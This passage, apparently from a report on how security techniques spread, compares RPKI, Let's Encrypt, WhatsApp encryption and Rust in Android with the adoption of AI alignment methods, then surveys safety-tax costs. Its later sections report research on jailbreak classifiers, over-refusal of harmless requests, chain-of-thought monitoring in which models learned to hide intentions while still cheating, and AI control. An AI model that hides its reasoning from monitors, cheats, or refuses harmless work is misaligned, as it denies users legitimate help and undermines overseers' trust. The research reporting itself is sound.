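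Engineers have since turned to a lighter method called ASPA, in which a network publishes a signed list of the providers it buys connections from. Other networks can then spot routes that don't fit these lists, and routers don't have to sign each announcement. The number of networks publishing these lists rose from 87 to 556 during 2025, according to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026). Hurricane Electric put the share of networks publishing them at 2.5% by July 2026.

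### Why RPKI got further

RPKI is much more effective than BGPsec when only some networks have adopted it. Suppose a route crosses four networks, each with an even chance of having adopted. BGPsec protects the route only if all four have, which happens about 6% of the time. RPKI stops a false announcement travelling through the same four networks if any one of them uses it to filter, which happens about 94% of the time. Real networks don't adopt at random, and a false route blocked in one place may still arrive another way, but RPKI's advantage is large enough to remain despite both complications.

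RPKI also needs fewer handovers than DNSSEC. An address holder can usually publish an authorisation by dealing only with a registry, whereas a domain owner may depend on a hosting company and a registrar to get the key details to the registry. The process can stop at each extra company, as it did for 39% of the Cloudflare domains with keys.

RPKI also benefits its adopters more directly than domain signing does. A carrier that filters routes avoids sending its own customers' traffic to the wrong place, and a company that publishes authorisations makes its services less likely to become unreachable. A registrar that signs a customer's domain gets almost none of the benefit and may be blamed if the domain breaks.

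The risk of outages does not fully explain why DNSSEC spread more slowly than RPKI, because RPKI mistakes can also take networks offline. According to Kentik, a faulty authorisation cut off all of North Korea's small internet, and RPKI spread anyway. A lack of large firms cannot explain DNSSEC's slow progress either, since GoDaddy hosted many domains. In RPKI's case, the large carriers and cloud companies had both the power to spread it and a reason to use it.

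An alignment method could face the same problem as DNSSEC if a laboratory, a cloud provider and the laboratory's business customers must all act before any of them benefits. Making each step easy would help, but the method would probably spread faster if the laboratory could do all of it alone.

Governments pushed for both DNSSEC and secure routing, as the FCC's chairman did in 2012, so that pressure can't easily explain the difference. RPKI also covered a majority of routes before the White House published its roadmap in September 2024. Madory describes its growth over the previous four years as remarkably steady, with no sudden jump that might be linked to a government announcement.

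Government pressure may still have encouraged companies to cooperate. In May 2025, while the FCC was examining routing security, USTelecom (2025) published a guide to signing and filtering with contributions from AT&T, Comcast, Google Cloud and others. At the MANRS meeting in June 2026, Nick Hilliard of the Irish internet exchange INEX pointed to European rules that increasingly cover companies' suppliers. He said that if the industry didn't write good standards, someone else would.

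China's rollout was much faster. Between April and July 2026, the national registry CNNIC raised the share of Chinese routes with authorisations from 4% to 81%. CNNIC could move quickly because a few state-owned carriers account for much of China's internet. One authorisation has nearly 20,000 entries for China Mobile. But these figures cover only signing. If the carriers don't also filter, networks abroad can reject hijacks of Chinese addresses, but users in China remain exposed to hijacks of foreign addresses.

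## Champions and alarming events

Large firms spread many of the techniques described so far, but somebody first had to build them and get the firms interested. A champion is a person, team or organisation that works to get others to adopt a technique. Some build the tool, some raise money for it, some persuade people inside the organisations that have to act, and others publicise which organisations have not adopted it. Most of this work takes years.

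### Two projects and a reluctant industry

Let's Encrypt began as two separate projects. In 2012 Alex Halderman at the University of Michigan and Peter Eckersley at the EFF were leading work on a protocol for issuing and renewing certificates automatically, while Josh Aas and Eric Rescorla at Mozilla were planning a free certificate authority. According to Aas and colleagues, the groups heard about each other and combined their efforts in May 2013. Had they stayed separate, website owners might have had to choose between incompatible systems, as they did with secure file transfer.

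The non-profit they set up had no full-time employee until April 2015. Staff at Mozilla and the EFF wrote most of the early software, and engineers from Cisco and IdenTrust helped with the equipment. The founders' employers were therefore paying for the project well before the first sponsors committed money in late 2014.

The hardest people to persuade were probably at IdenTrust, the certificate authority that agreed to vouch for Let's Encrypt. The founders had already made a few unsuccessful offers to buy another authority's trusted certificate, and were now asking IdenTrust to help a newcomer give away what authorities normally sell. Aas recalls in ISRG's ten-year history that the request had no precedent and IdenTrust had little reason to listen, but the founders needed only one authority to agree.

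They also made sure no single company controlled the result. By 2019 the non-profit had ten directors, including representatives of major sponsors, universities and public-interest groups.

### Working inside WhatsApp

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and recipient can read a message, not the company that carries it. Moxie Marlinspike, a security researcher, launched an encrypted texting app in 2010 and later developed what became the Signal protocol, a free and open method for encrypting messages. TIME's *The Inside Story of How Signal Became the Private Messaging App* reports that his work received nearly $3 million from the Open Technology Fund, a non-profit that the US Congress finances. The app was secure, but in 2014 its users were still mostly security enthusiasts.

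Marlinspike therefore approached someone who already had the users. In late 2013 he met Brian Acton, a co-founder of WhatsApp, and suggested adding end-to-end encryption, according to *Taking Back Our Privacy*, a profile of Marlinspike. Facebook bought WhatsApp soon afterwards, but the plan survived. In November 2014 Marlinspike announced in *Open Whisper Systems partners with WhatsApp to provide end-to-end encryption* (moxie0, 2014) that WhatsApp's Android app had begun to encrypt messages, though not yet group chats or pictures. For much of 2015 he made trips to Mountain View to work with Acton on the rest.

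They finished in April 2016. The encryption now covered messages, attachments and calls on every kind of phone that WhatsApp supported, including old Nokias and BlackBerrys. More than a billion people used the app each month (moxie0, 2016, *WhatsApp's Signal Protocol integration is now complete*), and users only had to install an update to get the encryption.

WhatsApp could also phase out unencrypted messages because it controlled the app at both ends. Once a user's phone had detected that a contact's app could encrypt, it sent that contact only encrypted messages. Old versions of the app would eventually expire, after which new versions would reject unencrypted messages from anyone. Email providers can't reject all unsigned mail in the same way because they don't control the software that other senders use.

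Other companies used the same protocol more narrowly. Increment, a software magazine, reports that Facebook Messenger and Google's Allo added it in 2016 and Skype in 2018, but only for conversations that users specifically started as private. Among the major services, only WhatsApp then encrypted everything by default. Neither the protocol's quality nor ownership can explain the difference, since the services shared a protocol and Facebook owned both WhatsApp and Messenger. WhatsApp's founders wanted the encryption, and their app carried no advertising. The other services may also have faced technical obstacles that WhatsApp did not, so the comparison doesn't prove that the founders' support was decisive.

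Acton left Facebook in 2017 and put $50 million into a foundation to develop Marlinspike's own app, Signal. By 2020 Signal had tens of millions of users, while WhatsApp had about two billion. Marlinspike reached far more people by helping a company that already had an audience than through his own app, even though the app was good and well funded.

### Rust in Android

Google's Android security team had to persuade colleagues rather than other companies. Much of Android is written in C and C++, languages in which a small mistake can let a program read or overwrite memory it should not touch. Attackers can use these memory-safety flaws to take over a phone. The programming language Rust gives similar control over the hardware, but its compiler (the tool that turns code into a working program) rejects most code that could contain such mistakes.

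The team concentrated on new code and left most of the old code in C and C++, which avoided an enormous rewrite. Each new component in Rust was safer whether or not anyone converted the rest, so in terms of the threshold model there was no threshold to reach.

The number of memory-safety flaws in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that they made up less than 20% of all Android security flaws in 2025, for the first time. Their share had been above 70% in 2019. Rust was not the only cause of the decline, especially early on, because Android developers wrote very little Rust before 2023. They also used other memory-safe languages, such as Java and Kotlin, and added protections that make remaining flaws harder to exploit.

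Google has found one potential memory-safety flaw in Android's Rust code, which is about five million lines long, and found it before release. That is 0.2 flaws per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 for Android's C and C++ code. The ratio is 5,000 to one, though Google more cautiously puts it at over 1,000 to one. One flaw is too few for a reliable estimate, and people have had less time to find flaws in newer code. But even if the Rust code contained ten more, the C and C++ code would still have about 450 times as many per line.

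The team probably won over more developers with its figures on code review and rollbacks. Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of a similar size and spent about 25% less time in review. Google rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Many engineers worked in both languages, which makes the comparison fairer, but Google did not assign the languages at random, and teams may have chosen Rust for projects that suited it.

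If these savings are real, the safer language now saves its users effort overall. Google first had to train its developers, and Vander Stoep suspects that their growing expertise explains why review times for Rust improved between 2023 and 2024. An evaluation made only at the start would have overestimated the effort Rust requires. Safety staff at an AI laboratory could face the same difficulty when they propose a method that nobody there has used.

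### Telling owners about a problem

Many people who want others to adopt a technique have no product to offer and no friends inside the company, but they can still write to those responsible. Zeng, Li and colleagues tested how much this achieves in *Fixing HTTPS Misconfigurations at Scale* (2019).

The researchers looked for websites with common HTTPS faults, such as outdated encryption, missing intermediate certificates or a certificate about to expire. In the larger of two rounds, in March 2018, they drew random groups of 1,000 sites. Owners in most groups received a message that described the fault and how to fix it, while the owners of 8,000 control sites received nothing. Some messages came from Google through Search Console, a free service that owners sign up for, and others came from the University of California, Berkeley. The researchers also varied the subject line, the language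 and whether the text stressed technical details or the effect on visitors. They then checked every site daily for 56 days.

Between 7% and 34% of the notified sites fixed the problem, depending on the fault, but many would have done so anyway. The messages raised the repair rate by roughly a quarter to a half for some faults, though the difference from the control group was under ten percentage points for every fault. The wording of the messages had no detectable effect.

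Delivery was only part of the problem. Owners opened 61% of the messages sent through Search Console, yet most did nothing. Only 65 people from both rounds answered a survey linked in the messages. Several respondents contacted by Berkeley suspected a scam, and one wrote "Havent [sic] got a freaking clue who you are".

In a second experiment, by contrast, messages to site owners had no detectable effect on whether they replaced their certificates. Chrome and Firefox had announced that they would stop trusting certificates from Symantec, a large certificate authority, and would show visitors a full-page warning from April 2018. Zeng and colleagues wrote to the owners of 665 affected sites and did not contact another 50. After 40 days, about 90% of the sites had replaced their certificates. The control group was small, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed, but the messages had little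 to add because Google, Mozilla and others had publicised the deadline widely, and any owner who missed it would lose visitors.

Messages seem to work better when the problem already harms the site's owner. Zeng and colleagues cite an experiment by Vasek and Moore on websites infected with malicious software, in which 62% of notified owners cleaned up their sites, compared with 45% of those who received no message. An infection can hurt the owner's business, whereas slightly outdated encryption mostly puts visitors at risk.

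Writing to whoever manages many sites may also work better than writing to each owner. Cloudflare fixed all 30 of its sites in the sample that had missing linking certificates. On Amazon's main network, where customers usually manage their own servers, about a quarter of the sites with the same fault were fixed.

### Firesheep

In October 2010, the programmer Eric Butler drew wide attention to a well-known weakness in how many websites kept users logged in. When someone logs in, the site gives their browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends with every later request to identify the user. Many sites encrypted the login page but nothing after it, so anyone on the same open wifi network could copy the cookie and use the account.

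Butler released Firesheep, a free add-on for the Firefox browser that did this automatically. It displayed the names and photos of people nearby who were using certain vulnerable sites, and double-clicking one opened that person's account. In *Firesheep* (2010), his announcement on the blog codebutler, he wrote that people had discussed the problem "to death" while popular sites kept ignoring it.

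Within three weeks of Firesheep's release, GitHub, Dropbox and two other services on the list had taken steps to protect their users (Gallagher, *Firesheep, three weeks later*). Hotmail offered HTTPS for the first time in its fourteen years, but its more than 300 million users had to find the setting and turn it on. Facebook announced a similar option in January 2011 (Rice, 2011, *Building More Secure Applications for Users*).

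Campaigners then pressed companies to go further. Access, a human rights group, had started a petition asking the world's 100 most popular websites to support HTTPS. In April 2011 staff at the security firm Sophos wrote an open letter asking Facebook to make HTTPS the default. Cluley welcomed the change more than two years later in *Facebook (finally) turns on HTTPS secure browsing by default*.

Facebook (2013) gave practical reasons for the delay. Games and other outside applications ran inside Facebook's pages, and browsers won't display unencrypted content within an encrypted page, so Facebook gave their developers 150 days to convert them to HTTPS. Distance was another problem, because setting up an encrypted connection could require two extra trips between the user and the server. This added about 40 milliseconds in Vancouver but 600 in Jakarta. Facebook placed equipment closer to its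 users and found ways to reuse earlier connections before switching everyone over. By then about 35% of users had enabled HTTPS themselves.

Google had made HTTPS compulsory for Gmail nine months before Firesheep appeared. Dark Reading reports that the change needed no extra hardware and used less than 1% of the processing power on Gmail's servers. Encryption therefore already took little computing power, at least for a company like Google, and computing power was not the main obstacle at Facebook. Twitter moved faster than Facebook and made HTTPS the default in 2012, about a year after introducing it as an option, according to eWeek.

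The timing suggests that Firesheep sped up the companies that could act easily and pushed others to start or hurry work that still took years. Some may have been preparing already, since three months is a short time to add encryption to a site as large as Facebook. An email describing the same weakness could have raised awareness, but Firesheep also let anyone in a café hijack an account, which increased the danger to users and meant that companies that delayed risked angering them.

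### The 2013 surveillance disclosures

Edward Snowden's disclosures had a wider effect but are harder to evaluate. The IETF responded in 2014 with RFC 7258, *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack*, which treats mass surveillance as a technical attack that protocol designers should counter where they can. APNIC's *Ten years of Let's Encrypt* (2026) links this document to the broader spread of encryption. However, the RFC applied to people who write standards and could not make websites adopt encryption.

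Several of the projects that flourished after the Snowden disclosures were already under way. The founders of Let's Encrypt had begun working together in May 2013, a month before the first disclosures. Marlinspike had been working on encrypted messaging since 2010, and Facebook's engineers had spent years on the switch to HTTPS by default, which they completed in July 2013.

The disclosures increased demand. Large sites adopted HTTPS more readily after the public learned about surveillance, and Increment reports that several major platforms approached Marlinspike's organisation about using its protocol. The disclosures may also have made it easier to raise money for Let's Encrypt, whose first sponsors committed in late 2014. Without them, some of these projects might have remained small or run out of funds, so such events may affect more than the timing of adoption.

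Demand alone did not lead to wide adoption when a technique was still difficult to use. When WhatsApp finished its rollout almost three years after the first surveillance disclosures, EFF wrote that end-to-end encryption had until then served people with trade secrets, enthusiasts and whistleblowers. Millions of others had presumably heard about the surveillance but either didn't care enough to switch or found switching too much trouble. A serious AI accident might likewise lead laboratories to adopt safety methods that already work on their systems, but it would be a poor time to start developing new ones.

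### Champions who failed

The champions people remember are mostly the successful ones, who write histories and win awards. Suppose that 100 techniques each have a determined champion and ten of the techniques spread. Anyone who studies only those ten will find a champion behind every success, even though 90% of champions failed. Measuring how much champions help would also require knowing how often techniques without champions spread, and nobody keeps a list of those techniques.

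Many of the success stories also come from people who took part in them. These people know their own efforts best and may underestimate everything else that helped, although they aren't necessarily boastful. Aas (2025), in *A Note from our Executive Director*, says that Let's Encrypt can't claim all the credit for the growth of web encryption.

Encrypted email is a counterexample. In 1991, Phil Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a program that encrypts messages so that only the recipient can read them. It was free and had capable, committed supporters for decades, but most people never used it. Each user had to create a pair of keys, keep the secret one safe, obtain the public keys of everyone they wrote to and check that those keys were genuine. Their correspondents had to do the same. PGP therefore required a lot of work from each user and had a strong network effect, and advocacy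 removed neither obstacle.

WhatsApp's apps create and exchange the encryption keys automatically. Users can compare a 60-digit number or scan a code to check that nobody has interfered, but their messages are encrypted even if they never do. As with SSH, the designers accepted a weaker check so that ordinary people could use the system.

FreeS/WAN's automatic encryption had a committed champion too, John Gilmore, but he could not overcome its bootstrapping problem.

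Marlinspike has not always succeeded in getting companies to adopt his work. Foresight Institute's *Moxie Marlinspike* credits him with Convergence, a proposed replacement for the certificate authority system that browsers use to check websites' identities. Browsers still use the old system. Replacing it would have required the main browser makers to change how they decide which sites to trust, whereas WhatsApp could encrypt its users' messages without any other company's agreement.

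## What alignment methods cost a laboratory

A laboratory that can adopt an alignment method alone must still decide whether the method is worth the alignment tax. Researchers who study models trained to reason at length often call this the "safety tax". *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces research on the tax to work by Askell and others in 2021.

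The tax has several parts, and a method can score well on one and badly on another.

| Part of the tax | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Training compute | Chip-hours spent on safety training |
| Running cost and delay | Extra computing per request, and extra waiting time per answer |
| Lost capability | Change in scores on tests of maths, science, coding and so on |
| Wrong refusals | Share of harmless requests that the system turns down |
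| Engineering labour | Staff time to build, test and maintain the method |
| Later release | Days or weeks added before launch |

There is much more published evidence on running cost, capability and refusals than on labour and delay.

### Filtering requests and answers

Anthropic has published running costs and refusal rates for successive versions of its Constitutional Classifiers. These are AI models that check users' prompts and the main model's answers, and stop the exchange if it seems to help with, for instance, making chemical weapons. They are mainly meant to catch jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Anthropic trains the classifiers on examples that a model generates from a "constitution", a list of rules about what is allowed.

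Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that their first prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product. They then expanded the list of permitted topics, adjusted the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model. The improved version blocked over 95% of a set of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised running costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

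The refusal figure comes from 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, so it represents only about 19 extra refusals. The rules behind that figure covered only chemical weapons. With broader rules that included biological and nuclear weapons, the same approach refused about 1.74% of traffic. Refusals also rose more noticeably for questions about chemistry.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that needs much less computation. As a model writes, it computes large sets of internal numbers called activations. A "linear probe" multiplies these by learned weights and adds up the results to score how harmful the exchange looks. The probe adds almost no computation because the main model computes the activations anyway. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word), while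 a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. Only the 5.5% of traffic that the probe flags as suspicious goes on to a full classifier.

The reported costs show where the saving came from. An intermediate design, which used a small classifier instead of the probe, cost 27.8% as much as the previous generation. The small classifier accounted for about 77% of that. The second stage, which received about 10% of traffic, accounted for the rest, or 6.4% of the previous generation's cost. Using a probe eliminates nearly all of the small classifier's cost, and sending 5.5% of traffic to the second stage instead of 10% reduces the 6.4% to about 3.5%, which matches the final figure that Cunningham and colleagues report.

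Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the new system adds roughly 1% to the computing needed for Claude Opus 4.0. This is not strictly comparable with the older figure of 23.7%, which was for a Sonnet model, because a classifier adds a smaller percentage to a model that costs more to run. Still, 3.5% of 23.7% is about 0.8%, which is close to the new estimate. Testers also found serious weaknesses less often than in any earlier version, so the saving did not come from weaker protection.

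The improvement in refusals is less clear. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the new system flagged 0.05% of requests. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but Cunningham and colleagues also give a rate of 0.073% for their version of the previous generation, and the drop from that is only about a third. Most of the apparent improvement may therefore come from earlier changes or from differences in measurement.

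Neither paper reports the delay per answer, but Sharma and colleagues designed their classifier to score an answer as the model writes it, so users don't have to wait for the complete text to pass a check.

### The effect on an annual bill

Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion a year on computing to answer users' requests, and classifiers check every request. If the classifiers increase computing by 23.7%, they cost $237 million a year. Reducing that increase to 1% lowers their cost to $10 million and saves the laboratory $227 million a year. This assumes that traffic stays the same and that computing for classifiers costs as much as other computing. If only a tenth of the spending is on models that need the classifiers, the added costs and the savings are a tenth as large.

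A laboratory that can't get more chips to cover a method's overhead loses customers, because it can serve fewer requests. With a fixed amount of computing, an overhead of 23.7% cuts the number of requests it can serve by about 19%, and an overhead of 1% cuts it by about 1%.

The saving can easily justify the cost of the research. Cunningham and colleagues' paper has 29 authors. If all of them had worked on it for a year at a cost of $1 million each, the laboratory in the example would recover the $29 million in about seven weeks. A laboratory that spent $100 million a year on computing would need more than 15 months. Large laboratories therefore have the most reason to make safeguards cheaper, and smaller ones can benefit if the large ones publish their methods.

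### Lost capability

In 2022, OpenAI reported that training InstructGPT on people's ratings of its answers had made the model worse at some reading comprehension and translation tasks. Mixing in some of the original training text recovered much of the loss, but not all. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later study by Lin and others, which found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Of the remedies they tried, merging models worked best, though a slight loss remained. Laboratories still adopted human-feedback training because people preferred the resulting models.

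Safety training can do much more damage to models that reason at length. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. They used two kinds of refusal, short direct ones and ones that followed a long chain of reasoning.

Direct refusals cut harmful answers from 60.4% to 0.8%, but the average score on three maths and science tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the model's score before it was trained to reason. The longer refusals lowered the average by only 7.1 points, but the model still gave harmful answers 30.8% of the time. One of the three tests has only 30 problems, so small differences mean little, but the 31-point fall is too large to dismiss as chance.

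Much of the damage seems to come from how the training changes the model. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained three smaller models on the same direct refusals. Ordinary training, which adjusts all the weights, again made the models safer but worse at reasoning. They then tried LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction. A table of weights with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns contains 16 million numbers, but the smallest LoRA correction to it needs only 8,000.

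This tiny correction made the models about as safe as full training did and kept their reasoning ability close to the original, with slight drops in a few cases and improvements in others. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suggest that refusing harmful requests needs only a simple change to the weights, and that full training also makes many unnecessary changes. They tested plain harmful questions, not jailbreaks, and the method did not work well for preserving the ability to follow instructions.

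Even if a model keeps its reasoning ability, it may start refusing harmless requests. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects in the Qwen3 family of open models, using LoRA throughout. The wrong refusals in the table are for questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process.

| Model size (parameters) | Reasoning score before | After direct-refusal training | Wrong refusals before | After direct-refusal training |
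|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 45.0% | 40.6% | 5.2% | 83.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 64.9% | 64.0% | 1.2% | 61.6% |
| 4 billion | 74.5% | 74.3% | 0.8% | 32.0% |

After direct-refusal training, the largest model in the table refused nearly a third of the harmless questions, which would be intolerable in a commercial product. The reasoning scores alone would not reveal this, because they barely fell.

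In Lee and colleagues' own method, the model writes its training examples. They tell it that a prompt is harmful and should be refused, collect its reasoning and refusals, discard any that a safety filter rejects, and train the model on the rest. The smallest model's reasoning score fell by one point, and it wrongly refused 6.4% of the harmless questions. However, it still gave harmful responses to about 40% of the prompts in one standard test, so these small losses came with only limited safety.

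Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, tried to remove the conflict between safety and reasoning from the training process itself. Each training step moves the weights in some direction. If s is the direction that improves safety and r the one that improves reasoning, the two conflict when their dot product, s·r, is negative. In that case the method replaces s with

s′ = s − (s·r / |r|²) r.

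For example, if r is (1, 0) and s is (−1, 2), then s·r is −1 and s′ is (0, 2). The step keeps only the part of the safety improvement that doesn't oppose reasoning. This protects reasoning approximately, because the calculation is exact only for very small steps.

Average scores on maths, coding and general knowledge rose from 45.9% to 47.4% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, fell from 65.5% to 64.8% for one with 7 billion, and rose from 73.4% to 73.8% for one with 14 billion. For DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, Sun and colleagues report only a general-knowledge score, which fell by 1.3 points.

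The paper's claim that the method effectively eliminates the safety tax is true only of reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter model's average rate of wrong refusals across three tests rose from 4.7% to 22.3%, even with extra training to prevent them, and to 47.7% without it.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, recommends measuring safety, usefulness and people's preferences together instead of assuming that safety always makes a model less useful. The studies of reasoning models support this advice and suggest that a large loss of capability is often a sign of crude training, which a laboratory can improve. But most of them used small open models, so frontier laboratories may see different losses.

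### Training, labour and release dates

Safety training can require very little computing. Huang and colleagues' direct-refusal training took ten minutes on eight high-end chips, and training on the longer refusals took 15. Reinforcement learning, in which a model repeatedly attempts tasks and learns from scores, needs more computing. Lee and colleagues' method took about a seventh as long as one reinforcement learning method on their smallest model. Sun and colleagues needed 1,024 chips to train DeepSeek-R1. However, a laboratory does this training once per model, but runs a classifier on every request.

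Few researchers report how much labour a method takes, but according to the list of contributions in Cunningham and colleagues' paper, 14 of its 29 authors worked on the infrastructure for the probes and classifiers. So even a method that adds only 1% to running costs may need a sizeable engineering team, and a laboratory without one could find the method hard to copy.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that laboratories are more likely to use a safety technique if it is simple to implement and hardly reduces capability. Its method adds artificial text to the data a model first learns from, so it needs no new algorithm and fits into existing training. The method appears to affect general capabilities only marginally.

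Testing also takes time and money. Anthropic paid outsiders $95,000 to look for jailbreaks in the first Constitutional Classifiers. Sharma and colleagues estimate that about 183 active participants spent 4,720 hours on this, or about 26 hours each, which puts the pay at about $20 an hour. The total cost was higher because Anthropic's staff had to run the programme, grade the results and fix what the testers found. If the testers had all worked at once, the search could have finished within a week, so any delay depends heavily on whether a laboratory tests while it finishes the model or waits until the end, and on how many rounds of fixes it needs.

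### Leaving a model's reasoning alone

Some alignment methods require a laboratory to avoid doing certain things. Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Staff or another AI model can read this text for signs that the model plans to cheat or deceive. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and other organisations asked developers to take care not to lose this ability. Their paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), explains why the reasoning is readable. Current models can't carry out a long series of steps in a single internal pass, so they use the written text as working memory. They also learned to write from human text, so they tend to reason in ordinary language.

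Developers could lose the ability to read a model's reasoning by rewarding reasoning that is short, tidy or inoffensive, or by building models that reason in numbers instead of words. Korbak and colleagues ask developers to develop tests of readability, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to train and release. For example, if reasoning becomes harder to follow during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model.

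Nobody will know how much a laboratory gives up through this restraint until somebody builds the alternative. Shorter reasoning would be cheaper to run, and a model that reasoned in numbers might be more capable. Restraint could even reduce safety. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that correcting a model's reasoning directly might make it much better aligned, and that a firm commitment never to do so could rule out useful methods.

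A 2025 OpenAI paper, *CoT Monitoring*, gives some idea of what developers give up to keep a model's reasoning monitorable. When researchers rewarded models for reasoning that passed a monitor's checks, the models at first became both more capable and better aligned. With too much of this training, they learned to hide their intentions and still cheated at a significant rate. Developers who don't train the reasoning this way forgo the initial benefit, a loss the paper calls a "monitorability tax".

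Researchers have since begun to measure readability. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) used an AI model to score whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. Several frontier models scored highly, but the scores cover ordinary reasoning and can't show whether a model could hide something if it tried.

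OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tested whether a monitor could detect particular behaviour. Across 13 evaluations, monitors that read a model's reasoning did much better in almost every setting than those that read only its actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor. Reinforcement learning did not noticeably reduce readability in the two large training runs it examined, though much larger runs still might. Monitoring worked badly in one test, which looked for models telling users what they wanted to hear.

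OpenAI also uses "monitorability tax" for a measurable cost, the extra computing needed to answer when a laboratory runs a smaller model that reasons for longer instead of a large model that reasons little. The smaller model can be nearly as capable and much easier to monitor. OpenAI trained each model only once and did not count the extra time users would wait, so the true tax is uncertain.

The tests are still improving. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that an apparent fall in readability late in one training run was a statistical error. By then the model had mostly stopped the behaviour that the test was designed to detect, so the results were largely noise.

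Another OpenAI study, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, reports that current models have difficulty controlling what their reasoning contains. This is somewhat reassuring, because they should also have difficulty deliberately keeping incriminating thoughts out of it.

A laboratory that wants to avoid training on a model's reasoning also has to keep checking that it hasn't done so by accident. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, reports in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that this happened in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. It was at least the second such incident at Anthropic. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI had a similar problem with some recent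 models and discovered it only after building a system to search for it.

### A limited safety budget

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* sets out a way to predict which safety methods a laboratory will adopt. In this model, a developer will sacrifice only so much usefulness for safety, and it spends this "safety budget" on the methods that reduce risk most per unit of usefulness lost. Suppose a laboratory will give up at most 5% of its computing. It won't use a classifier that adds 24%, however well the classifier works. If the classifier adds only 1%, the laboratory can use it and still have 4% left for other methods.

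Such a laboratory becomes safer if researchers make methods cheaper or more effective, so that the same budget reduces risk more, or if somebody persuades it to increase its budget. The model fits a developer that takes the risks seriously but fears that a competitor will catch up. It can also fit a developer that cares less, if staff who do care can bargain with it, perhaps by threatening to resign. These employees can choose the methods they think reduce risk most for a given cost and see whether the company keeps the bargain.

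Some AI safety researchers hold the related view that a laboratory uses a sufficiently reliable alignment method when the pressure to use it exceeds the inconvenience. Pressure may come from the laboratory's leaders or its employees. Inconvenience includes more than the cost of compute. A method might need code in a programming language that few machine-learning engineers use, a process with many more steps, or skills that the laboratory lacks, such as managing large numbers of human raters. It might also require an independent team whose objections the company has to take seriously.

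On this view, laboratories can leave good methods unused for different reasons. A laboratory that doesn't care at all needs more pressure to adopt even an easy method. If it cares somewhat, making the method more convenient may be enough. If the method makes the product uncompetitive, even strong pressure on one laboratory may fail.

Redwood Research points out about its own model that pressure doesn't always favour the methods that reduce risk most. A company may be responding to regulators, the public or poorly informed staff, whose ideas about safety differ from those of the people who best understand the risks. It will then choose whatever satisfies those groups at the lowest cost, which may be "safety theater". External assessors may likewise concentrate on the risks they can explain to their audience, and the company will then do the same.

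In such cases, Redwood suggests judging a method partly by its political feasibility, meaning how hard it would be to get companies to use it. That depends on the burden on the company and on whether outsiders can understand the request and check that the company has complied. Redwood also sees more value in methods that still work when a company adopts them half-heartedly. This is one reason it gives for its interest in AI control, which aims to prevent harm even from a model that is trying to cause it, and which outsiders can test more reliably than they can test whether the model is aligned.

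## What AI laboratories have adopted, and which promises held

A laboratory with a limited safety budget is likely to adopt first the methods that cost it little or improve its product. The record since 2022 mostly fits that prediction. Training on human feedback, which customers noticed at once, spread to every major laboratory, while methods that let outsiders check a laboratory's claims spread slowly. Laboratories have kept some of their safety promises, but most of the leading laboratories have weakened their pledges to stop if a model becomes too dangerous.

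The table lists early, well-known uses at leading laboratories. Research on most of these techniques began earlier.

| Technique | Early adopter | Some followers | Who gains most directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | OpenAI, 2022 | Anthropic and DeepMind, 2022; Meta, 2023 | Users, and so the laboratory |
| Misuse classifiers | OpenAI, 2022 | Meta, 2023; Anthropic (for weapons), 2025 | Business customers and the public |
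| System cards | OpenAI, 2022 | Anthropic and Meta, 2023; xAI, 2025 | Customers and researchers |
| Dangerous-capability tests | OpenAI, 2023 | Anthropic, 2023; Google DeepMind and Meta, 2024 | The public |
| Watermarks in images | Google, 2023 | Amazon, 2023; OpenAI (as metadata), 2024 | People who see the images |
| Outside testing before release | OpenAI and Anthropic, 2023 | Google DeepMind and Meta, by 2026 | The public and governments |
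| Published alignment audits | Anthropic, 2025 | OpenAI, 2025 | The public and other researchers |

### Why every laboratory trains on human feedback

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the modern form of this method in 2017 as alignment work, to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write as a formula. In one demonstration, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons in which a person judged which of two short clips looked better.

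For a language model, the training usually has three steps:

1. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them.
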